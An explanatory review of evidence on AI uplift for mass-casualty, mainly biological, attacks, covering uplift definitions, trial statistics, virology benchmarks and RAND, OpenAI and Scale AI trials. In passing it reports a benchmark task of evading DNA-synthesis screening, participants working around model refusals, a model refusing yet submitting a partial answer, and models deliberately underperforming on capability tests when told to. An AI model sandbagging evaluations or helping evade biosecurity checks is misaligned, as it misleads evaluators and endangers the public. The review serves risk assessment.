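# AI Assistance in Mass-Casualty Attacks: The Evidence and Its Use in Law

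## What uplift means and what a mass-casualty attack requires

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out multi-step tasks. Many of the abilities that help a chemist or a security engineer could also help someone who wants to kill. In 2023 a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Companies and governments have since run many such evaluations, and legislatures have written duties for AI developers that are defined by a stated scale of death, injury or property loss.

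Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources, usually the internet. They make this comparison because showing only that AI can help with an attack is not very useful, since a library can help too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, narrows uplift to the added ability of a non-expert to plan or carry out a high-consequence attack, beyond what public tools alone would allow.

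Others define uplift differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The British government's AI safety institute applied the word to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve human performance. That last usage can mislead readers of company reports, because a model can be far better than its predecessor and still leave a would-be attacker no more capable than before.

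Marginal risk applies the same comparison to society as a whole. It is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and public information already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) developed the idea for models that anyone can download. Its method has six steps, which *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists: identify the threat, assess the risk that exists without the model, assess the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) urged policymakers to focus on marginal risk and included search engines among the older technologies to compare against. Most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines,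 according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, since it offers no way to weigh added risk against added benefit.

### Relative and absolute gains

A gain can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two measures can rank the same cases differently. If AI raises somebody's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the chance doubles but increases by only one percentage point. A rise from 40% to 60% is smaller as a ratio (1.5 times) but larger as a difference (20 points).

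Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has judged its trials with experts by the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores of written protocols by 1.82 and access to Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's threshold of 2. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the better protocols were any good, because it is 2 whether scores rise from 3 to 6 out of 100 or from 40 to 80. It also shrinks when the comparison group improves, even if the people with AI can do just as much as before.

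The distinction between relative and absolute uplift matters most for strong actors. Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly resourced groups to gain little in relative terms because they can already do so much. But a modest improvement for a group with specialist staff and advanced equipment may add more in absolute terms than a large improvement for a beginner.

### Four choices behind every uplift figure

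An uplift figure depends on who the user is. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still short of expertise and practical ability. Organised groups can pool skills and turn information into operations. Insiders may already have access that others lack. Even "novices" can differ in background. In the chemical part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject and excluded people with a completed degree, while the nuclear part had no minimum. People with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

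Researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists, so they use students and professionals, who don't share terrorists' motives. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One said that participants' inexperience is also a problem, because someone who has never used a chatbot may show little uplift today and much more after six months of practice.

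It is hard to decide what the comparison group should be allowed to use. An internet-only group made sense when search engines returned only links to pages that people had written. Search engines now include AI, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, so the group "without AI" may be getting some. The comparison group could use last year's models instead, since attackers have them too. That isolates what the new model adds, but if testers compare each release only with its predecessor, each increment can look small while the total grows large. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

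A trial takes months to design, run and publish, and by then the developer has usually replaced the model. The model may even change during the trial. Another interviewee described one that began to refuse requests it had earlier accepted, after an update that the researchers did not control. Some readers want to know how much people can do with AI now, while others want to know how much they could do with the same model after years of practice, and one short trial cannot measure both.

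Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that reduce harmful use. A trial with safeguards on measures the product the public can use, while a trial with them off comes closer to measuring the model's underlying ability. That ability matters if a user defeats the safeguards or if the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to modify. Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model and found uplift above their threshold in the radiological domain only. After Amazon added further training and filtering, the uplift in a repeat test no longer exceeded the threshold. The second result does not contradict the first, because the system had changed.

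### The stages of an attack

To carry out a mass-casualty attack, a person must first form a lasting intention to kill many people. They must then make a plan, obtain materials and equipment, produce a working weapon in sufficient quantity, and deliver it to the intended victims, without an accident or the police stopping them. Gupta and colleagues divide the process for chemical and biological attacks into eight elements, one of which covers protecting the attacker and evading defences.

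A language model works with words, images and code, so it can help most directly with planning. It may also help someone solve problems that arise during laboratory work. It does not supply money, premises, controlled materials or hands-on skill. Biology in particular requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly, although specialists dispute how high a barrier this still is. Chan and colleagues conclude that the uplift seen so far is mainly in digital tasks.

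An attack also requires intent. In a podcast from RAND (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes bioweapons uplift as the lowering of technical, operational or motivational barriers. If a plan starts to look feasible, a person who would have given up may carry on, and trials with volunteers who don't want to hurt anyone will not detect this effect. Cyberattacks differ in that their tools are software, so production and delivery also take place on computers, but whether anyone dies depends on what those computers control.

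No ethical study can test every step of a mass-casualty attack. Experts rated the plans that Gupta and colleagues collected, but nobody carried one out. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from the historical record.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the standard historical case, largely because it had resources that one would expect a terrorist group to lack. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the sect produced and released large amounts of what it hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria, but these releases appear to have harmed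 no one.

On 20 March 1995, members of the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, from the late 1990s. But the sect's chemical work was also unreliable. It made only small quantities of several other agents, and several of its attempts to assassinate individuals with chemicals failed.

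*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the fullest study of why the sect's biological weapons program failed, draws on insiders' accounts. At the launch of its first edition, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a person with the right chemical training can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek calls the failure "over determined". The sect most likely never had a potent agent, but if it had, the difficulties of growing it, keeping members safe and dispersing it would each probably have defeated the effort.

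Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many had alleged. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one group, and Bleek attributes the sect's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. If bungling was the main problem, the case is less reassuring about AI than it first seems, since catching a beginner's mistakes is roughly what a good adviser does. But an adviser only helps people who listen, and the sect had a short attention span and little patience with technical problems. Still, failure did not discourage it from trying again, or from turning to chemical weapons when biological ones did not work.

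### Five steps and a multiplication

Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and success at one step doesn't change the chances at the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.1%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how help at one stage differs from help across the chain.

| Chance at each step | Chance that all five succeed | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
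|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3.1% | – | – |
| 90% at one, 50% at four | 5.6% | 2.5 points | 1.8 times |
| 70% at all five | 16.8% | 13.7 points | 5.4 times |

Bringing an attacker close to mastery of one step raises the overall chance of success less than moderate help with every step. Even certainty at one step would only double that chance, to 6.25%. A trial of a single step can therefore show a large effect when the overall odds have barely changed. It can also show almost no effect when the model gives modest help with the four untested steps.

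This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is probably untrue of real attacks, since skill and money tend to go together. If half of all groups are competent, with a 90% chance of success at every step, and half are incompetent, with a 10% chance, the average at each step is still 50%. But the average chance of completing all five steps rises to about 29.5%, nearly ten times the original figure. Almost all of that chance belongs to the competent groups, which an average over many users would not show.

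The simple calculation also allows only one try at each step. With three independent tries, a 50% chance of completing a step becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five rises to about 51%. Aum's persistence suggests that attackers may keep trying, though every further attempt costs money and gives the authorities another chance to notice. Dependence between steps can also work against the attacker, because someone who relies on one AI system throughout may carry an early error through every later step. If one step is nearly impossible, help with the other four achieves almost nothing.

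### Reading the results of a trial

Researchers prefer to estimate uplift at any of these steps with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign participants to a group with AI access or a control group without it. Random assignment tends to balance the groups in talent, motivation and all other traits, including unmeasured ones, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI.

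Uplift is hard to measure in a trial because luck can also make the groups' results differ. In an invented trial with 50 people in each group, 10 succeed with AI (20%) and 5 without it (10%). The estimated effect is an increase of ten percentage points, or a doubling of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation, runs from about −4 to +24 points. The method for building such intervals captures the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a trial, and readers can loosely treat the interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. This interval includes zero, so researchers would call the result "not statistically significant", meaning that luck alone could fairly easily produce a gap of that size.

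But the interval also includes a gain of 20 points, so the result is consistent with both no difference and a large one. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points and the result would be statistically significant. The smaller trial has little power, which is the ability to detect a real effect. If AI doubled success from 10% to 20%, a trial of that size would miss the effect about seven times in ten. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state what a small study does and does not have the power to show.

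A trial can also miss an effect because control participants use a chatbot at home, the model refuses to answer, or the researchers chose a pathway on which AI is little use. As one of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, a null result on one pathway does not rule out an effect on others. These possibilities do not make a non-significant result evidence of danger. A small trial that does reach significance is also likely to exaggerate the effect, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals rather than just labelling results "significant" or "non-significant".

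Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that uplift studies should drop formal hypothesis tests and describe how AI changes people's work at each step. They reason that regulators do not currently face a single go/no-go decision. Such descriptions would be valuable, but the argument is weaker wherever a company or a law ties an obligation to a threshold, because somebody then has to decide whether a model has crossed it.

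A trial can support the claim that uplift is too small to matter only if its whole confidence interval lies below the smallest effect that would matter, which researchers must specify in advance. Gupta and colleagues did this by requiring a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the rating scale, both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. This strict rule guards against false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect.

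## Tests of models' biological knowledge

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so much of the published evidence on biological risk comes from benchmarks, which test the model alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an answer key or marking scheme. Because a model's answers vary, researchers usually run it through the benchmark several times and average the scores. They compare the average with the score of human experts on the same material, called the baseline. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in mid-2025.

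A benchmark's value depends largely on where its questions come from. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Epoch AI thought many of them read like a science quiz. ProtocolQA is closer to laboratory work, as models must find errors that the research organisation FutureHouse inserted into published protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). OpenAI has used its own version, with free-text answers instead of multiple choice. But the inserted errors may not resemble the ones beginners make, and an attacker can look up the correct protocol, as Epoch AI points out.

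### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge, including tacit knowledge. Its 322 questions cover topics such as virus isolation, genetic manipulation, tissue culture and troubleshooting. Each one describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test. The questions concern methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leave out openly hazardous material. They are also meant to be questions that a web search wouldn't answer.

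Because a specialist in one part of virology may know little about the rest, the test's developers scored virologists on questions from their own specialties. The virologists could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. The test's developers reported that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists when they compared each one with the model on questions from that person's specialty.

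The marking probably explains part of why specialists get fewer than a quarter of the questions in their own field right. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose there are four statements, and someone judges each correctly 69% of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.69⁴). Someone who judges 81% of the statements correctly gets about 43% of the questions right. A much smaller difference in how often o3 and the virologists judge a single statement correctly could therefore produce the gap between their scores, which is roughly twofold. Guessing also helps little in this format, since a random pick among the 16 possible combinations is right about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for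 an ordinary question with four options.

Scores have risen since then. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 48%. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model, which was released to a limited group in June. Both GPT models outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Pannu (2025) cited the comparison with virologists in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

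The claim that a model outscored every expert is weaker than it sounds, because experts often answer only some of the questions in SecureBio's tests, and a score based on a few questions depends a lot on luck. On World Class Bio, another of these tests, GPT-5.5 beat everyone except one specialist, who had answered just two questions. Some of the virology problems are also so specialised that, in Epoch AI's view, they approach the limits of what experts agree on, so an answer marked wrong may sometimes be a disagreement with the person who wrote the key. Still, a model that beats specialists in their own field, even when the specialists can search the internet, has knowledge that a novice would otherwise struggle to find.

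### Writing protocols and fixing experiments

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October of that year. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. A model first beat them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was up to 60% higher than theirs in relative terms, which puts it at about 61%.

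Experts scored 44% on the biology questions about troubleshooting. A model first beat that score in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or about 83%. Models did not exceed experts until mid-2025 on questions with images, which imitate what a novice might ask while following a protocol, for instance about possible contamination or an instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks.

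The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can write protocols by scoring their instructions for experiments with both peaceful and harmful uses. On its ten-point scale, a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing, so the experiment could not work. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked a selection of them in a real laboratory. Language models do the routine marking because expert graders are expensive. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a RAND report by Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), studied automated marking of models' answers and protocols for the same reason. The laboratory check matters because a protocol can score well and still fail if the grader misses the same errors as the model that wrote it.

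Models did less well when the institute asked them to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases, even from general instructions, but they struggled to complete the whole design. One error was joining the pieces in the wrong order.

### Tasks instead of questions

AI agents, models connected to software tools, can attempt such jobs from start to finish, and newer benchmarks score the finished work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks: designing fragments of DNA that fit together, getting a DNA order past suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences, and writing code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA.

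The baseline came from biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory practice and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and spent 175 hours in total.

| | DNA fragment design | DNA-order screening | Robot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%* | refused | 90% |
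| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%* | refused | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | refused | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts (average) | 33% | 22% | 20% |

*The model refused at least half of the attempts.

The scores include partial credit and leave out refusals, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for fragment design covers only the attempts it did not refuse. If refusals counted as zero, its score would be at most 50%. The score that leaves out refusals is closer to the model's underlying ability, and the score that counts them is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Some answers combine a refusal with help. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often declined to help with the screening task and then submitted a partly correct solution. In SecureBio's later tests, a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals set a new high score on that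 task with a known method that would be inconvenient in practice, while the version meant for release refused.

The human scores probably understate the experts' ability. Biologists normally design DNA fragments by hand or with dedicated software, but the benchmark required them to write a program, and some lost marks for coding errors. Liu and colleagues also suspect that early feedback would have helped the experts divide their time better. Only nine to thirteen people completed each task, and their results varied widely. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that agents can do this work than it is of how far they outperform a skilled biologist using familiar tools.

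### From a score to a danger

A benchmark's questions and answers may be in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly measures memory. Leaks are unlikely to explain all the high scores, because models also beat experts on the UK institute's private questions. But results on private questions are harder for outsiders to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on three leading models with STREAM, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, and found that each included useful details that the others left out. Epoch AI concluded that when a test's content is secret, readers can do little more than trust the company.

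Once nearly every model answers a benchmark question correctly, the question no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a set of hard ones still was. Recent gains were mostly in those hard tasks, which the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Models have still not mastered biology. On *LifeSciBench*, a benchmark of professional research work, the best of five models passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

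People sometimes call a test saturated once a model outscores experts, even if there is still room for higher scores. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because the score exceeded the expert baseline. Epoch AI thinks this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was 43.8%.

Producing a physical result is harder than giving a correct answer. Liu and colleagues tested a small part of this step by having an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write code for a real robot to join pieces of DNA. A human assistant supplied the manufacturer's instructions, told the model where the materials were and passed on error messages until the code ran. All three attempts succeeded, a better rate than in simulation, perhaps because the model received the error messages. But this was a routine procedure with a commercial kit,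 and a person had set up the laboratory.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a more ambitious experiment, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a harmless procedure for copying DNA, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The final version yielded 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA. The model's advice clearly improved a physical outcome, but scientists still did the handling, and many of the promising changes had smaller effects when they repeated the tests. A robot reproduced the relative gain from one early improvement fairly well, but produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. OpenAI suggests that subtleties of manual cell handling, which are hard to put into a protocol, may be part of the reason.

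How reassuring this gap is depends on how important manual skill is. Epoch AI thinks sceptics somewhat overstate its importance, because not all tacit knowledge is manual and virologists don't single out manual skill as the main obstacle. Sceptics also point to the need for equipment and premises, which existing tests barely cover. Epoch AI notes two possible replies, that quite a lot of people already have access to such facilities and that an attacker may not need them. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go much further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. They also want better benchmarks, organised around the tasks on which success depends. Trials with people are needed to test whether someone could actually use the guidance.

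### What a low score can rule out

Despite these limits, people still run the tests because they cost less than trials, anyone with the questions can repeat them, and they allow comparisons across companies and years. A low score can also be good evidence of safety, even when a high score is poor evidence of danger, because a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help much with a weapon.

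A low score on a benchmark that most harmless models pass is more informative than a high score. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models capable of serious help would score high, but so would 80% of models that are not capable of it. Someone who initially sees a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 23% after a high score, but lower it to about 6% after a low one.

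The leading models no longer fail these tests. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that it could not clearly rule out the relevant risk. Epoch AI largely agreed, although it did not think the tests gave strong evidence that amateurs could build biological weapons. The benchmarks were most useful for ruling out risk, and they can mostly no longer be used that way for frontier systems. They may still be useful for ruling out risk in smaller models, as may harder tests that today's systems still fail.

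Ruling out danger also requires that the model does its best. If it refuses, or if testers give it too little time or the wrong tools, the score will understate its ability. For this reason, OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, and SecureBio worked with the company's external content filters switched off. A model might also underperform on purpose. The UK institute found that models can do this when researchers tell them to, without getting worse at harmless tasks. As of December 2025, it had not caught any model doing so unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reason for care with more recent models. In discussing tests of the model's behaviour, it warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and it refers to findings about models' awareness of being under test. This is not evidence that any model has hidden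 biological knowledge, but it does mean that a surprisingly low score from a strong model is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

### Biological design models

Everything so far concerns language models, which developers train on human writing. Developers train biological design models on DNA sequences, protein structures or other laboratory data instead. These models can propose new proteins or stretches of genetic code, and their users are usually expert scientists. According to Pannu, language models could increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack, while design models could raise the "ceiling of harm" by making worse pathogens possible.

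In the best-known result so far, researchers in 2025 used AI to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made the genomes in the laboratory, and some produced working viruses. Pannu calls this an important proof of concept for how AI will be used in pathogen design. It shows that a model can generate a whole working viral genome, which is considerably more than adjusting one protein. It doesn't show that a model can design a virus that infects people, let alone one that spreads between them and causes severe disease. Pannu says that current models have significant performance limitations and treats a general ability to design working viruses as a future possibility. The work is also weak evidence of what novices could do, since it took specialists to build and test the genomes.

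Language models may narrow that last gap by operating the specialised tools for their users. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could manage the first steps of using such tools, which might lower the expertise an attacker needs. The study did not measure the agents' design abilities, and Lee and colleagues recommend targeted tests of them. In SecureBio's tests of a longer protein-design process, GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed earlier models on every task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning. SecureBio's tests score designs on a computer.

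## Trials of planning and computer-based biology tasks

A benchmark shows what a model can answer when given a good question. An attacker would have to think of the questions and recognise a good answer, so researchers also run trials with people. In the trials below, participants produce a written plan, an answer or some code, without handling microbes.

### Two early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND red-teaming exercise in which twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios included one about a doomsday cult and another about a private military company. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use a language model from the summer of 2023. RAND tested two models, which it did not name, and assigned access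 at random. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

Eight specialists rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology would work, and four security experts judged whether the operation would. All eight then met for two days, heard the reasons for each plan's highest and lowest ratings, and rated it again. RAND combined the biological and operational ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. This makes sense because good logistics can't make up for unworkable biology, and a geometric mean gives a lower score to a plan with uneven ratings. A plan rated 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan rated 3 and 3 gets 3, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

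| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Across both models, the teams with AI averaged 3.30, slightly below the internet-only teams. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan came near 7, the lowest "satisfactory" rating. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time.

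That conclusion is stronger than a comparison of twelve teams can support. Apart from the averages, each figure in the table comes from a single team, and RAND estimated that the trial could detect only differences of about one point or more. The team with model A beat the internet-only team by 1.23 points in one scenario and lost by 1.20 in another.

The results of three extra teams suggest that a team's members mattered more than its model. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, though both had a model. A team skilled at getting round models' refusals scored 5.24, the best of all fifteen, but RAND's review of its chat logs and interviews with its members suggested that this was mainly due to diligent reading of published research. The experts also did not discuss this team's plan jointly, a step that lowered the other plans' marks by more than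 half a point on average.

Safeguards affected the comparison too. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its teams mostly went back to searching the web. Model B gave more information, but in small pieces that the teams had to check. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a model lacked information or refused to provide it. The chat logs help a little, because RAND found nothing in them that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over the internet.

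OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with individuals instead of teams. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 "students" who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. In a supervised session of up to five hours, everyone did five written tasks covering the stages from choosing an idea to releasing an agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would come away with a complete plan.

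Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. With the model, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction sets a stricter threshold for each comparison, because a team that makes many will probably find a "significant" difference by chance. OpenAI adds that a single test of total accuracy would have met the ordinary threshold. It described the result as at most a mild uplift, which seems fair for a trial that could detect only very large effects.

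The experts' larger gain could come from their training, their model's lack of safeguards, or both. OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and the students spent some of their time trying to work around the refusals. Separating the two effects would require giving students the unrestricted model, which OpenAI kept for vetted experts for security reasons.

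Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that policymakers should treat both reports as a guide to better research, not as definitive. That caution applies even more now that the models tested are several generations old. RAND itself later published a paper in which Brent and McKelvey were much more alarmed, but they argued from examples of what models can do and did not run a new trial of this kind.

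### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on eight sets of computer-based tasks. These included the Virology Capabilities Test, the coding tasks of ABC-Bench, a long exercise in virology design, and sets on human pathogens, molecular biology and general research skills. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4, and could compare their answers. The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results.

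The 57 participants were novices in that they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a technical background and could program in Python. They did the coding and design tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one group, either with AI or without it.

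Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates overstates the gain. Odds compare successes with failures, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 4.16 to 19, a success rate of about 18%. This fits the reported rise in success rates from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. With the same starting point, the ends of the interval correspond to success rates of about 12% and 27%.

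The effect is still large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. On the questions about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3% respectively. The biggest gain was in designing DNA fragments, from 16.7% to 77.8%. But nobody in either group scored anything on the ABC-Bench task of getting a DNA order past suppliers' checks.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens, but 25.3% to 32.5% on molecular biology. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these sets. Time alone can't explain the novices' success, because the control group had just as long and scored poorly. But experts with 90 minutes might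 have outscored the novices.

The trial's well-known 13-hour limit applied only to the virology design exercise, the one task set where AI did not help. People with AI scored 53.4% on it and the control group scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI did not help because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, which left the models little to find. If so, much of the models' value on a task like this is in finding the right source, which an attacker would not be given. The exercise had other problems, including instructions that omitted a section the marking scheme depended on, so it is weak evidence either way.

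The results on the shorter questions come from ten people, and usually only two of them attempted each question. They alternated between conditions on a fixed schedule, so this part of the study was not a randomised trial. Everyone also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gain, but the gain appeared on seven of the eight task sets, so a few lucky answers are unlikely to have produced it.

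According to Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, nearly 90% of participants indicated no meaningful barriers to getting information. This figure comes from participants' written comments, which a language model sorted into categories. In those comments, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but some of them may have asked nothing that a model would refuse. About a quarter of the AI users did mention a refusal at least once. The figure shows that safeguards rarely got in the way of these tasks, but not that they would fail against an openly malicious request.

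### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models on the same questions without a person. The models often did better than the participants, even though they answered in one go and the participants had hours, the internet and several models to consult.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
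| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the clearest case of people adding something. But a few participants found its questions in full online, as they did for one other set, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

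On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7%, 16 points less than o3 had scored by itself (43.8%), although they could have copied its answers. By a rough calculation, novices could get this score by following a model as good as o3 on 58% of the questions and doing no better than the control group on the rest. In practice many used other models, and they didn't simply accept or reject an answer. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

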